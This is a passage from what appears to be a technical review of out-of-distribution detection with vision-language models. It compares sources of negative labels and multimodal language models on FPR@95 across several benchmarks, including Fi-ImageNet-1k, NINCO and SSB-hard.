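Rozumnyi and colleagues compared sources of negative labels on the 655 images of Fi-ImageNet-1k. They took the 5,000 words from WordNet least similar to the names of the trained classes, which worked better here than the usual 10,000. They also took 500 names generated with EOE's fine-grained prompt. The "correct names" are the 522 labels that human annotators gave the test images. The methods with negative labels all used the NegLabel formula without groups, except EOE with its extra penalty.

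| FPR@95, % | Best score without negative labels | WordNet | EOE | Generated siblings | WordNet and siblings | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 87.0 | 80.2 | 79.7 | 73.4 | 71.7 | 33.6 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 84.0 | 75.3 | 74.7 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 21.5 |
| AIMv2-L | 82.9 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 60.6 | 62.1 | 15.1 |
| PE-Core-L/14 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 66.7 | 55.5 | 55.5 | 8.2 |
| MetaCLIP2-H/14 | 76.3 | 77.3 | 69.0 | 55.1 | 56.8 | 9.2 |
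| OpenCLIP-H/14 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 68.2 | 53.6 | 54.4 | 8.7 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 71.8 | 74.0 | 66.6 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 7.8 |
| SigLIP2-g | 71.8 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 51.3 | 51.2 | 6.0 |
| Mean | 77.8 | 74.6 | 70.2 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

The generated siblings beat both WordNet and EOE on all eight models. Adding the WordNet labels to them made almost no difference on average, which fits the explanation that names of distant classes do little to help with lookalikes. With siblings, SigLIP2-g accepted 51.3% of the images, compared with 64.4% for the best ordinary classifier.

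The comparison with EOE is less clear, because EOE had 500 names in total for 1,000 classes, while the sibling method had 20 for each class. EOE's average error also varied between sets of generated names, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

EOE's error also depended on its prompt. On images whose object was closely related to its original ImageNet class, the error was 71.4% with the fine-grained prompt and 94.9% with the near-OOD prompt, compared with 83.1% for MCM. The near-OOD prompt is designed to produce names from other domains, so it excludes the related classes that these images show.

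The error stopped falling at around 59%, with 20 to 40 sibling names per class. It rose to 60.9% when Rozumnyi and colleagues used every name from ten rounds of generation, about 74 per class, possibly because many slightly worse matches can together outweigh the right one. Suppose a real bagel has a cosine similarity of 0.31 with "bagel" and 0.29 with each of its siblings. Its score is 0.27 with 20 siblings but only 0.09 with 74. To keep accepting such bagels, the developer has to lower the threshold, which lets more donuts through.

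Siblings can also be the wrong choice for other images. The next table gives the mean error of the same eight models on several test sets.

| FPR@95, % | WordNet | Generated siblings | Both | Correct names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | |
| NINCO | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| SSB-hard | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

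ImageNet-1K has few plant classes, so the siblings of its classes include few plant names, while WordNet has many. A developer who doesn't know which unseen objects will appear would do better to use both sources.

Ordinary classifiers still do better on NINCO. The eight that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had a mean error of 27.9%, compared with 40.7% for the vision-language models with both sources of names. But the classifiers had the advantage of training on ImageNet-1K photographs, and the 27.9% uses the best of 21 scores for each classifier. Generated names are therefore most useful for the closest lookalikes, and they don't replace a trained classifier.

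### Whether only the names are missing

Errors are low when the detector is given the correct names, so Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the representation is good enough and that the negative vocabulary limits detection. In their view, the models already encode the difference between a tayra and a weasel, and a detector needs only the word "tayra" to use it.

The experiment supports this for most images. Only the names change between the WordNet column and the last one, yet the mean error falls from 74.6% to 13.8%. The photographs must therefore show the difference between the classes, and the image encoder must preserve it. Unlike the oracle tests on classifier features, this test uses no example images of the unseen classes, so it can't succeed by learning the style of the test photographs.

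A detector given the correct names has a list of exactly what will appear in the test. All 522 of those names match something in it, while most of the roughly 19,600 generated sibling names match nothing. The 45-point gap in error between the two lists therefore reflects both the correct names missing from the generated list and its thousands of extra names, which can match images of trained classes better than the correct trained names do. Adding the 522 correct names to the 19,600 siblings would separate these effects. If the error stayed near 14%, missing names would be the main problem.

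The test set is also biased towards objects with names, because the annotators kept only images whose object they could identify. If they sometimes adopted the wording of GPT-5.4's descriptions, the siblings GPT-5.4 generated may match the final labels more often than they would match labels chosen independently.

On the bird and car datasets, however, errors were still around 60% even with the correct names. These results come from CLIP-B/16, the weakest of the eight models on Fi-ImageNet-1k, and a newer model might do much better. But they show that a model given the right name can still fail to match it reliably to the picture. For closely related species, the model's representation may still limit accuracy.

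The models may also have seen the "unseen" classes many times, because the very large collections of web images and text they learned from probably include tayras, donuts and fur seals under their own names. Chen and colleagues note that the rules of this task allow such overlap. The overlap doesn't matter to a bakery that wants to reject donuts. But it means that a good result shows the model can recognise a familiar object missing from the list, and is weak evidence of how it would handle objects that were also missing from its training data.

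Some of those objects have no established name. A species that biologists have not described, a prototype or an unexpected scrap on a food-sorting line may need a description instead, such as "a grey flake of plastic". A vision-language model accepts descriptions, but someone has to think of them. Cao and colleagues point out that a language model may suggest poor names if it lacks information about the trained classes, for example because they are new or highly specialised.

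Developers of narrow systems may be closer to the favourable case, because they can write a short list of names by hand and avoid thousands of irrelevant ones. A bakery knows most of what it sells, and a biologist counting sea lions knows which other seals live on the same coast. The food results suggest that a short list could work well for the bakery, but the bird results suggest that it may work less well for the biologist.

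### Asking a multimodal language model

A multimodal language model, which takes in images and writes text, could make the list of negative labels unnecessary. Given a photograph of a donut, it can write "donut" even if nobody has suggested the word.

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave several multimodal models the full list of 1,000 ImageNet names and told them to choose one. The models sometimes gave a name that was not on the list. Often this was only a different name for a trained class, so an answer outside the list does not reliably show that the object belongs to an unseen class.

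To correct for this, Kisel and colleagues replaced each answer outside the list with the most similar name on it. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.8% to 62.8%, so at least 10% of its original answers were outside the list even though a trained class was correct. A detector that rejected every answer outside the list would wrongly reject more than the usual limit of 5% of trained-class images. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, so the problem may be much smaller in stronger models.

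The same correction would be harmful for an unseen class. If a model correctly outputs "donut", the most similar name on the list may well be "bagel", and the correction would replace the correct label with the classifier's original wrong one.

In Kisel and colleagues' test, GPT-4o reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a SigLIP 2 model and 90.0% for an ordinary classifier, EVA-02. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may have closed the gap. These figures do not measure how well the models reject unseen objects, because about 4% of the images showed no trained class and any answer to them counted as correct. The test also left out most wildlife species because their images are so hard to label.

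The 2026 paper *Vision Also You Need* uses multimodal models for detection itself. Its method, with LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, detected far-OOD images better than EOE did. Far-OOD images are easier to detect than near-OOD ones, so this comparison does not show whether the models can tell a donut from a bagel.

A more direct approach is to let the model answer that nothing on the list fits. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 this option when it described images for their annotators. It had to either choose one of the 1,000 names or state that none applied and give a more specific name. They did not measure how well these answers detected images outside the 1,000 classes. Doing so on Fi-ImageNet-1k would be partly circular, because the answers had helped to decide which images belonged in the test.

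A fair test would need images that people had labelled without the model's help, including ordinary bagels as well as donuts. It would also need a numerical score, such as the probability that the model gives to "none of these". With only a yes or no answer, a developer could not adjust the detector to reject 5% of bagels and compare it with other detectors by FPR@95.
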